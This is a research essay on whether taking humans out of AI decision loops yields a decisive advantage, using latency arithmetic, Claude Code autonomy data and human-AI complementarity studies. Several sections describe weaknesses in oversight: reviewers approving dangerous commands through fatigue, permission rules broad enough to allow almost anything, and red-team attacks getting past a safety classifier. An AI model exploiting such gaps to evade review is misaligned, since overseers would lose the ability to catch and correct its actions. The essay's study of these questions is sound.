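# Where removing humans from AI decision loops gives a decisive advantage, and where it does not

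## What does it mean to take humans out of the loop, and what would count as winning?

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) use it for augmentation, meaning that AI assists people who still make or approve the decisions. For example, a doctor reads the system's suggestion before writing a prescription, and a programmer reads the code it wrote before accepting or rejecting it. Regulators rely heavily on augmentation. The European Union's AI Act makes effective human oversight a primary safeguard, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

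Suppose one company, army or state, the defector, lets its AI act alone. All its rivals have equally good AI, and the only difference is that on their side a person decides whether to act on the AI's conclusions.

Whether the defector would win matters because competition can lead actors to abandon a promise of human oversight. If removing people gave an overwhelming lead, every actor that preferred to keep them would have to follow or lose. If the lead were small, or limited to a few kinds of work, rivals could keep people in most decisions at a tolerable disadvantage, and governments would have only a few areas to watch closely.

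*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) proposes comparing two firms that both have AI, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. This comparison fits the question here better than the one in older debates, which often set AI against unaided people.

### In, on and out of the loop

The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where sensors measure a system, a controller selects a response, a motor or valve carries it out, and the sensors measure again. The standard division of human control into three levels took shape in the debate over robotic weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) classifies a human as in the loop if the weapon can fire only on a human command, on the loop if the weapon fires by itself but an operator can override it, and out of the loop if it selects targets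 and fires with no human input. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) applies nearly the same scheme to AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software.

Suppose a grocer has an AI system that forecasts sales and orders from wholesalers. With the grocer in the loop, the system drafts an order for forty crates of milk at ten in the evening and sends it only after the grocer approves it the next morning. With the grocer on the loop, the system sends the order itself and notifies the grocer, and the order stands unless the grocer cancels it. With the grocer out of the loop, the system orders, switches suppliers and negotiates prices day and night, and the grocer sees the accounts at the end of the month.

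The forecasts are equally good in all three versions. Decision latency, the time between receiving information and acting on it, falls from a night to a few seconds, but the milk lorry still drives at the same speed. The shop can also handle more orders, because the number is no longer limited by the grocer's attention.

*Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) defines "out of the loop" as a process that runs from start to finish without human intervention, supervision or approval. Its example is a maintenance system that detects unusual vibration in a machine, predicts a failure and dispatches a technician. People can still do work in such a process, as the technician does here by making the repair, but the technician has no part in the decision to go.

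*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* offers a finer scale, which sorts agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Its main claim is that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability, so a developer can take one model with one set of tools and build it to consult its user before each step or to run unattended. A defector can therefore have the same system as its rival and differ only in how much it lets the system do on its own.

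In practice, people are moving outwards along this scale. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a shift to humans on the loop as confidence grows. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found this shift among users of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%, so they seem to be monitoring the agent instead of approving each action. In August 2026 the company stopped asking for approval of each action by default on most of its paid plans. Users had been approving 97% of the prompts, and business customers who adopted the new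 mode shipped about 25% more code changes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's figures cover only its own product, in a field where most mistakes are easy to undo. Human approval still appears in 36% of the agent loops that *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* examined, mostly where an action is destructive, touches live systems, spends money or reaches outsiders.

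The labels also overstate human control. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one prompt after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, describes organisations that drift towards AI-led decisions while people keep the titles, sit on the committees and sign the documents. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the loop metaphor for deployed decision systems because it hides what the person actually does. Human Rights Watch had earlier faced the same problem with weapons, and counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter.

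The distinction between the defector and its rivals is less clear than the scenario suggests. A firm whose staff approve nearly everything is still slowed by human review but gets little judgement from it. The defector gains speed over such a firm and gives up almost nothing, but it loses a useful check that firms have when their reviewers catch real errors.

### Tool AI and its critics

The best-known argument that AI could simply remain an adviser is in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critique of a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that the institute assumed a very capable AI would be an agent. His counter-example was Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best, but leaves the driving to the user.

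Karnofsky separated choosing an action from carrying it out. A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, based on the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely outcomes and the alternatives, while the agent carries out the action. Where programmers can separate the two steps, they can write the second as a report instead of a command, and Karnofsky held that this was possible for most or all modern software. He thought a highly intelligent tool would be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent, since people would see its reasoning before anything happened. He allowed that people could eventually let the machine skip a particular review step in data collection, once that step had proved reliable.

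He also addressed an objection very close to the defector scenario, that some team would build an agent to gain power quickly and outrun the others. He replied that such a team would be ignoring ordinary caution out of greed, and that the remedy was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He did not argue that the team would fail, which leaves open whether the agent would give it a competitive advantage. Under a repost of the argument, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, one commenter listed high-frequency trading, autopilots and guided missiles as cases where machines that act already had the advantage in speed and capability, and another pointed out that a tool is easy to turn into an agent.

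The essayist Gwern Branwen developed these objections into a two-part argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which calls reliance on tool AI a "highly unstable equilibrium".

One argument for removing humans is economic, since agents act better and faster. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, then no improvement to the algorithm can more than double the system's speed. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which says that the gain from speeding up one step is limited by that step's share of the total time. As the AI improves, the person becomes relatively more expensive, until it may be profitable to install a machine that is worse in many respects but quicker or cheaper. Overseers can also be scarce. Gwern points to the US Air Force, which struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones. Customers also want results more than advice,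 just as someone who asks for directions would usually rather be driven there.

An AI that is free to act also learns and infers better, because it can choose what to look at, how long to compute and which data to gather next. A textbook toy problem shows how large the gain can be. A learner must locate a threshold on a line, to within a fraction ε of the line's length, by asking which side of the threshold various points fall on. It needs on the order of 1/ε answers if the points are picked at random, but only about log₂(1/ε) if it picks each point itself, because it can then halve the remaining interval every time. For a precision of one part in a thousand, that is ten questions instead of roughly a thousand.

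Gwern finds the same pattern at every level of machine learning, from networks that concentrate on the relevant part of an input to programs that design other networks. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman strength, since it could explore positions that no human game contained. Fixed data can fail altogether when a robot arm must learn to grip, because a file of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips to learn from. There is also a short proof that an agent with enough experience to learn when acting is useless does at least as well as a tool, since it can always decline to act and behave as one. Gwern admits drawbacks, chiefly harder engineering and heavier computation in training.

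But much of this second part disappears against rivals with equally good AI. Focusing on the relevant input, choosing training examples and self-play all happen inside the computer, often before anyone deploys the system. A developer can train a model on millions of simulated actions and sell it to a firm that approves each real one. The defector still learns faster from acting in the world, because it can run more trials per day and choose the next one without waiting. This helps a lot where feedback is quick and easy to get, and very little where a trial takes a year.

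Boaz Barak disputes the conclusion for a different reason. Barak accepts that people will build agents and find them useful, but expects tools and agents to specialise, with neither driving out the other. *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023) compares using a language model for thinking to using a forklift for lifting. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion strongwoman, so it makes sense to treat strength as a property of the person and the machine together. Developers had used most of the computing to train models to predict how a text continues, and only a little to adapt them into assistants or agents. Many agents can share the same underlying model, as many drivers can use the same forklift. If most of an agent's intelligence is in that shared model, Barak concludes, many competing actors are more likely than a single dominant one.

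A competitor that removes humans from the loop would then gain little that its rivals don't also have. This argument depends on how developers split their training budgets, and it weakens as they spend more on teaching models to act. It also assumes that every competitor can get the underlying AI.

Barak and Edelman argue that events in large human systems become unpredictable beyond some horizon, past which even a much better mind forecasts no better than a simple rule of thumb. They therefore expect autonomous AI to excel at work that others can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design, but to have little advantage over AI-assisted people in long-term strategy. As they put it, "An AI engineer will be much more useful than an AI CEO." In support, they cite test scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Chief executives of firms with 250 or more employees had scored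 about 0.85 standard deviations above the average and doctors about 1.2, yet the executives earned three times as much. This evidence is thin. It suggests that firms do not choose their leaders mainly for test scores, but it does not show that a mind far outside the human range would gain nothing from planning ahead.

### Three sizes of win

Gwern's essay argues that there is pressure to remove people from the loop, but it doesn't establish how strong that pressure is. If agents are better than tools at everything, even slightly, the pressure exists everywhere, and the essay concludes that it "will always be there". But the gains in its examples vary enormously. Adaptive experiments can improve on a fixed design by 50% or so, while the learner looking for a threshold asks 99% fewer questions. How much a defector gains by removing people therefore has to be worked out separately for each domain.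 The essay also grants that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing at once may slow or stop the spread of agents.

The smallest kind of win is an edge, where the defector does somewhat better, say by shipping a quarter more code, and its rivals can absorb the difference or copy the method. Edges matter when they compound or when margins are thin, but many firms survive for decades alongside a slightly more efficient competitor.

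A niche advantage is a lasting lead in one kind of task that does not give control over other kinds. Such a lead can be total. Barak and Edelman observe that a ten-dollar calculator outdoes every human at arithmetic, and nobody fears that calculators will take over. This is partly because being better at arithmetic does not give control over anything else, and partly because everyone can buy a calculator.

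A decisive advantage is a lead so large and lasting that rivals can no longer contest the outcome. It can exist in one domain or in general, but only a general advantage amounts to dominance, which is the outcome that worries people. To achieve dominance, the defector would need decisive leads in domains that govern the rest, or a way to turn a lead in one domain into leads in others. It would also need time, because rivals who see themselves losing can take their own people out of the loop, which would end any lead that came only from doing so first.

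How much of an advantage removing humans from decisions can give depends on what limits the work in a given domain. Rivals who keep people in the decision are limited by reaction time and labour. In high-frequency trading and some cyber defence, both on Jadad's list of work best left to machines, events happen faster than people can respond. An AI system can also run in many copies at once, so a rival that needs a trained person to supervise each copy soon runs out of people.

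The remaining limits apply to the defector too. Physical processes still take time, and a promising drug must go through trials in patients, whoever ordered them. Reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. Law can forbid removing humans, as in a defence-surveillance project that *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* covers, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions however well the technology works. Lack of trust can also keep humans in the loop. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible corporate board would blindly follow an AI chief executive whose strategy it could not check.

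## How much speed does a human step cost, and how much can be won back?

A defector saves the time each round of work spends waiting for a person. How much this speeds up the work depends on what else takes time. Cycle time, the total time of one round, has three parts. Machine time, m, is how long the AI computes or acts. Human time, h, is how long the work waits for someone to notice it, read it and decide. Outside waiting time, x, is how long the work waits for things neither the AI nor a person can speed up, such as a delivery, a chemical reaction or a court date.

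If these parts follow one another, a round takes m + h + x with a person in the loop and m + x without one. The speed-up from removing the person is the ratio of the two:

speed-up = (m + h + x) / (m + x)

Four cases with invented but plausible durations show how widely the result varies.

| Work | m | h | x | Round with a person | Round without | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering an automated attack | 1 second | 9 seconds | 0 | 10 seconds | 1 second | 10 times |
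| Developing a drug | 1 month | 2 months | 72 months | 75 months | 73 months | 1.03 times |
| Writing software with a slow AI | 10 hours | 1 hour | 0 | 11 hours | 10 hours | 1.1 times |
| Writing software with a fast AI | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 0 | 66 minutes | 6 minutes | 11 times |

Removing two months of human deliberation makes drug development less than 3% faster, because the trials take six years either way, but removing nine seconds from the response to an attack makes the response ten times as fast.

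Much of h is usually spent waiting rather than thinking. The grocer's milk order sat overnight for a decision that took a few seconds, so having someone on duty in the evening could remove nearly all of that delay.

The formula is a case of Amdahl's law. If the human step takes up a share f of the round, removing it multiplies the speed by 1 / (1 − f), so taking out a person who accounts for 90% of the time makes the round ten times faster. Amdahl (1967) made the original argument about computers with many processors. Managing data took up about 40% of executed instructions and had to run in sequence. Amdahl thought designers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds, and concluded that this work would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the sequential speed.

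### Why better AI makes the human step costlier

In both software cases, human review takes an hour. When the AI needs ten hours, review adds a tenth to the length of the job. When the AI needs six minutes, review takes up ten-elevenths of the round, and a defector that skips it can finish eleven rounds while its rival finishes one. This arithmetic underlies the claim in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people become relatively more expensive as AI improves.

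The defector still saves only one hour per round. That hour matters a great deal if each round builds on the last, as when a programmer tests a fix, reads the error and tries again, but it matters little to a customer who wants one finished program by Friday. Where most of the time is spent waiting on outside events, as with the drug, a faster AI hardly changes the ratio.

Human steps may also take longer as AI improves, because there is more to read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each user prompt led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, or about 3,200 words in expert users' sessions. Reading 2,400 words takes ten minutes at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, but the median turn in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, measured from when the agent starts working to when it stops,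 lasted only about 45 seconds. Reading every word would therefore make the work take about fourteen times as long. This comparison is rough, because it sets an average beside a median and code takes longer to read than prose, but it suggests that few users can be reading everything.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that this burden could outweigh the help. Workers who used AI as an aid within their usual workflow were 24.3% faster than workers without AI. Those who handed whole tasks to it were 17.7% slower, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging its output. The AI tools of 2025 made more mistakes than today's, so the slowdown has probably shrunk. The study also compares these workers with unaided people, not with a defector, who would hand over the whole task and skip the review.

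### Speed contests and volume work

The value of a tenfold speed-up depends on how the rewards are divided. Suppose two traders spot the same underpriced share, and whoever orders first gets it. A trader who takes ten seconds gets nothing against one who takes one second, and would still get nothing after cutting the delay to two seconds. When the fastest takes everything, a small lead is worth as much as a large one.

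Suppose two firms process insurance claims for a fee per claim. The defector's AI finishes one claim a second. At its rival, a person spends nine seconds reviewing each claim, but nine reviewers working in parallel also finish one a second. The review delays each claim by nine seconds, which no customer will notice. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, it also adds ten cents to the cost of each claim. The defector has a cost advantage, which could be serious if margins are thin, but its rival stays in business.

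Engineers distinguish latency, the time one item takes, from throughput, the number of items finished per hour. An organisation can increase throughput by adding people, but this doesn't reduce latency, because nine reviewers looking at one claim would take at least as long as one.

A contest also has to be close for a small lead to decide it. The drug developer who skips human deliberation is two months ahead after six years. If luck in recruiting patients moves the finishing date by a year in either direction, those two months will seldom determine who reaches the market first. In electronic trading, rivals receive the same data at nearly the same moment and almost nothing else varies, so the human delay decides the outcome.

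An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, applies this reasoning to the military cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. AI can cut the time for the first two steps to almost nothing, but a person at the "decide" step keeps the whole cycle at human speed. The argument covers only a narrow class of decisions in which attackers and defenders race each other, and the article says people will still add value in planning, intelligence analysis and logistics.

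*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988), a well-known reply to Amdahl, helps explain why volume work loses less speed to a human step. It reports on three physics simulations run on a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence. For a job of fixed size, Amdahl's reasoning would allow a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200 times, but the Sandia team measured between 1,016 and 1,021. The difference arose because people who get a bigger machine usually give it a bigger problem, and the sequential part, such as loading the program, hardly grows with the problem.

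Some human steps take the same amount of time however much work AI does. If a manager sets a goal and a budget once per project, that step takes up a smaller share of the total time as AI does more work under that one decision. But when a person has to approve every item, the reviewing grows as fast as the output. Anyone who wants to keep people in charge without losing much speed therefore has to replace decisions about each item with decisions that cover many items at once.

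### Moving people out of the way without removing them

One method is to decide in advance. The grocer could approve a rule that lets the system order up to sixty crates of milk from any known supplier below a set price. The grocer still makes the decision, but does so before an order is needed, so h falls to zero for every order that fits the rule. This works even in contests of speed, as long as someone can foresee the situations that will come up.

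However, rules tend to grow broader. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A user with a rule that broad gets the defector's speed but has little more control than the defector.

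An organisation can also send people only the exceptions, which are cases that fall outside the rules or that the AI marks as doubtful. If a share q of items goes to a person, the average human time per item is q × h. In the nine-second example, referring 1% of items cuts the defector's average advantage from 10 times to 1.09 times. But each exception still takes ten seconds. If an opponent can choose when to create an exception, as an attacker often can, the average is a poor guide to who wins.

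Sampling recovers more speed in high-volume work. Suppose ten reviewers each need six minutes to check an item. If they check every item, they clear 100 an hour, and a faster AI only lengthens the queue. Checking a random 1% lets the same ten people oversee 10,000 items an hour and cuts the average human labour per item from six minutes to 3.6 seconds.

In exchange, 99% of the errors go out unseen. If one item in a thousand is bad, ten bad items go out every hour, and reviewers see one only about every ten hours, by which time about a hundred have gone out. They would notice a fault that suddenly spoiled 5% of the output much sooner, because an hour's sample of 100 items would almost certainly include a spoiled one. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a system that has started to go wrong in general, but it offers very poor protection against a single disastrous act.

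An organisation might add a full human check on any action it cannot undo. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls, each a single action such as running a command or sending a message, and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, ten reviewers who spent six minutes on each irreversible action and ignored the rest could cover 12,500 actions an hour. But Anthropic used an AI model to classify the actions, and a firm that copied this scheme would depend on its own classifier to identify the irreversible ones.

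A second AI can also do the checking. In Claude Code's default mode, a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or go outside the user's systems. The agent then usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user to approve each step. Such a checker adds a little machine time and almost no human time. The defector can install the same checker, so its remaining lead over a rival that uses it comes from the few cases the rival still sends to a person.

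An actor that combines all these methods has moved its people from in the loop to on the loop for nearly all decisions. It can still set rules, stop the system and investigate what happened, but it can no longer prevent most individual mistakes.

### How often people step in

Users of AI agents already oversee a smaller share of steps on complex tasks than on simple ones. In Anthropic's data from outside developers, published in February 2026, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This is partly because approving each step becomes harder as the number of steps grows.

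Between August and December 2025, Anthropic staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The longest 0.1% of unattended turns lasted under 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 and over 45 minutes by January 2026. These figures predate the switch to automatic checking as the default, so people probably take part in a smaller share of actions now.

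People still mostly choose what to do themselves. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions in Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. They also seem to review plans more carefully than single actions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, against 3% of its permission prompts. Reviewing a plan also takes much less time per action, because one decision covers many actions.

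The most common reason for interrupting the agent, accounting for 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or to correct it. Some of the human time in the formula therefore provides information that the AI lacks, and a defector that cuts this time also loses that information. The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and a defector would have to let it guess instead.

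### Tired reviewers and fading skills

Review is worth its delay only if the reviewers pay attention. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. During each session, the company running the test replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped six commands that the classifier would have let through, so adding their judgement to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

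Testers also got worse with repetition. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after answering fifty or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change.

These results come from the company that sells the classifier, and the testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, also designed attacks to get past the classifier, and 7% still succeeded after Anthropic had strengthened it. But the difference is so large that approving commands one at a time probably gives little protection. Rivals who replace this kind of review with something better therefore lose very little.

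The article in The Cipher Brief describes a case of such review that involved no AI. Microsoft had engineers in China write changes to government cloud systems. Because the Pentagon limits foreign access to sensitive systems, Microsoft paid "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the changes. The escorts knew less than the engineers and often did not understand what they were entering.

Sending people only the exceptions should reduce the number of prompts, and so the fatigue, but it means they see the hardest cases and never the routine ones that build skill. Mitchell and colleagues connect AI agents to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation, in which operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, and so are less ready when they have to step in. Much of the evidence on AI agents comes from early studies and users' own accounts,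 so it is not yet clear how quickly skills fade or how much of the loss people can regain.

The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose differ greatly in how much they slow decisions. Some lengthen each review, such as asking reviewers to write down their own view before they see the AI's, or to name the assumption behind an approval. Breaks, rotation between jobs, regular practice without AI, and planted errors that test whether reviewers are still paying attention take up staff time but don't delay any decision. An organisation in volume work can use both kinds, but one in a contest of speed can use only those that do not increase h. Grouping related actions for review can even save time, because the reviewer reads the background once.

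### How fast people can read and decide

The evidence suggests that people can't close the gap themselves by taking in and judging information much faster. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The unbearable slowness of being*, estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The senses gather about a billion bits a second.

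The estimate counts only choices that change the outcome of a task. In typing, for example, pressing a key harder adds nothing because the text comes out the same. English text is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, so a typist who produces ten characters a second reaches 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for tasks as different as typing and memorising.

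Some neuroscientists object that this limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recounts. The same paper gives a rate of about 39 bits a second for speech, much the same across 17 languages. But a human reviewer has to think deliberately to approve an AI's plan, and even 39 bits a second is tiny next to what a computer can produce.

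Elon Musk hopes to overcome this "bandwidth problem" with an implant that connects the brain directly to a computer, Scientific American reports. Today's implants restore lost abilities but do not exceed normal ones. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with paralysis who used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He kept a full-time job and averaged 56 words a minute, compared with about 160 in natural conversation. The fastest speech implant in the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reached 78 words a minute with a small vocabulary.

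Even a perfect implant might not help much with oversight. Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that more electrodes read the brain better but do not make a person form intentions correspondingly faster. The user also has to select and confirm what the device picks up, since it may detect a word the person was about to reject. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that an implant with a vast number of channels might convey language about as fast as a telephone call.

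Reviewers spend nearly all their time understanding what the AI proposes. Responding adds little delay, since a yes or no is a single bit and pressing a key takes a fraction of a second. To reduce the delay much, an implant would have to speed up comprehension, and Jiang leaves open whether a device could write knowledge directly into the brain. All the existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies, so there may be a faster stream of thought that nobody has measured yet.

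### Decisions nobody can make in advance

Human effort may also depend on the task. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a task as a series of E decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the AI cannot reliably predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. The person also spends some effort per decision on checking the output, correcting it and dividing up the work. If c stands for these three costs together, total human effort is:

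H = (ν + c) × E

Doubling the size of the task doubles the human effort, H. A better AI lowers ν and c, but H still grows with the task unless both reach zero, at which point the person only sets the goal. In a simulation of 5,000 decisions, 30% of them novel, human effort came to 0.84 units per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying one novel decision. With a more accurate AI that caught most of its own errors and needed less checking, it fell to 0.36.

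Liang acknowledges that the proportional growth follows from the assumptions, so the simulation cannot confirm it. The assumptions might also not hold. Software tests and computer-checked proofs can make checking take almost no effort, and an AI that learned a person's wishes during the task would have fewer and fewer questions to ask.

Human checking can take little effort even if it grows with the length of the task. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error only 37% of the time. If the work between checks must be error-free at least 80% of the time, a person has to check about every 22 steps. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a person has to check only about every 223 steps. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes checks about ten times rarer, and the defector's advantage from skipping them shrinks accordingly, unless the AI has become faster by the same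 factor.

Adding people helps less on one large project than on thousands of separate insurance claims, because people on the same project have to keep their work consistent. Under Liang's assumptions about coordination overhead, if AI makes each person ten times as productive, the fastest team size falls from 100 people to about 18, and the project still takes 55% as long as before. A defector avoids meetings between people, but its AI agents would still have to coordinate with one another.

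Removing people leaves the novel questions open, so the AI has to guess what its owner would have wanted. Guessing does little harm if the goal is fully specified and a machine can measure success, but then a rival hardly needs to consult its people either, so the defector gains little except in a race. The defector's lead in ordinary work is largest when people would want a say in many of the decisions. Liang gives the example of an owner who asks an AI to turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year. The owner may object to an app that is barely legal or collapses after six months, but the order rules out neither. An AI that never stops to ask would deliver sooner, and the owner would learn of those problems only after the app was running.

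## Do people still improve the result when the AI is better at the task?

The delay that a person adds may be worth accepting if the decision is better, but whether it is better depends on what it is compared with. A radiologist with an AI system might read scans more accurately than a radiologist without one, and still less accurately than the system would alone. Where the law requires a person to decide, only the comparison with the unassisted radiologist matters. For a defector whose rivals have the same AI, the comparison with the system alone matters, because the defector runs the system alone and competes with rivals' assisted radiologists.

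### Better than the person, worse than the AI

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) examined both comparisons in experiments where people worked with generative AI. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 effect sizes, each a measured difference between two groups, from 420 peer-reviewed papers. The team used Hedges' g to put test scores, error rates and completion times on one scale. It divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual results around their average. If exam scores have a standard deviation of ten points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

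People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.53). If results follow a bell curve, the average assisted person does better than about 70% of unaided people. But only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Excluding eight unusual experiments out of the 54 reduced the loss to −0.20. Results also differed greatly between experiments, so the average does little to predict the result in any single workplace.

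The second figure isn't quite the defector's lead in quality, because a defector runs the AI on every task, while the baseline in this comparison uses the person for tasks that people still do better.

The pattern is older than generative AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with simpler systems. The combination beat the person alone by an effect size of 0.64 but fell short of the better partner by 0.23. The loss came from tasks where the AI was stronger, on which adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 relative to the AI alone. Where the person was stronger, the combination beat both by 0.46.

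Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two tasks that used the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They were better than the AI at identifying birds, with 81% accuracy on their own and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong about it.

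The new analysis supports only part of this. AI again improved people's performance most when it was better than they were at the task, which is unsurprising because a stronger AI has more to offer. Synergy means that the combination outperforms both the person and the AI working alone. The only factor Vaccaro and colleagues now link to it is division of labour, in which the person and the AI handle different parts of a task. In 2024 they found no significant effect of dividing the work, but they had only three experiments to go on. The claim that a person worsens the results of a better AI therefore still rests mainly on the older data and on separate studies.

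How the type of task affects the result is equally unsettled. In the 2024 data, the losses occurred in decisions between fixed options (g = −0.27), while tasks such as writing or drawing showed a gain (g = 0.19) that could be due to chance. In the new data, the AI's lead over people is concentrated in decisions, which is consistent with the earlier result but does not replicate it. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in 2024, but in the new data they are associated with larger gains over the person alone. These are all correlations from many separate tests, and the team treats them as hypotheses to test in experiments.

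### Better models, the same grades

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a trial that shows how the human contribution can change as models improve. Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work without AI or with one of 13 language models. Their tasks were typical of their professions and took 26 minutes on average. Experts graded the results out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the $15 fee.

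On tasks of analysis and writing, people's grades averaged 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it. Merali also had models do these tasks alone. The models' grades rose by about half a point with every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best averaged more than 6. The grades of assisted workers stayed at about 4.3 whether they had an old model or a new one. Workers improved the drafts of weak models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, and made those of the strongest models worse.

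A firm that kept people in the loop would therefore have been more than half a point ahead of one that removed them when using the weakest models, and up to 1.7 points behind when using the strongest. At Merali's rate of improvement, a model needs nearly fifty times as much training compute to go from 3.5 on its own to the level of an assisted worker. Training compute in the sample grew about sixfold a year, so the person's lead would have lasted roughly two years.

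It is not clear why workers didn't hand in the better draft, which would have earned many of them the bonus. Merali suggests they stopped once the work seemed good enough. Workers also rated their use of the model at only 3.6 out of 5, so some probably wrote much of the text themselves. Most came from an online research platform and had no client to please. The comparison covers only short, self-contained tasks done through a plain chatbot, so it should not be generalized to a team that works with an AI agent for months.

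Each year of progress in AI models still cut the assisted workers' time per task by about 8%, while the quality of their work stayed the same.

### Right and wrong overrides

A person can improve on the AI's answers only by departing from them. Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer yes or no, and the doctor makes the final decision but never changes an answer they both gave. The final answers then match the AI's except where the doctor overrides it, so:

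accuracy together − accuracy of AI alone = share of right overrides − share of wrong overrides

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove that when a doctor works with a more accurate AI, the pair is more accurate than either alone if and only if the doctor's correct overrides of the AI outnumber the incorrect ones. A less accurate doctor can therefore still help, provided the doctor recognises the cases in which the AI errs. When the doctor is more accurate, the same test applies to the cases where the doctor defers to the AI.

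Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to data from seven medical settings. Clinicians first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's, then decided. Five of the settings used a simulated AI.

| Setting | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
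| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Clinicians using the AI were more accurate than either clinicians or the AI alone in three settings: spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions. These were the only settings in which clinicians alone were at least as accurate as the AI. In the other four, wrong overrides outnumbered right ones, though by only a small margin for inflammatory lesions. The last two columns do not account for the whole difference in accuracy, because clinicians occasionally changed their answer even when the AI had agreed with it.

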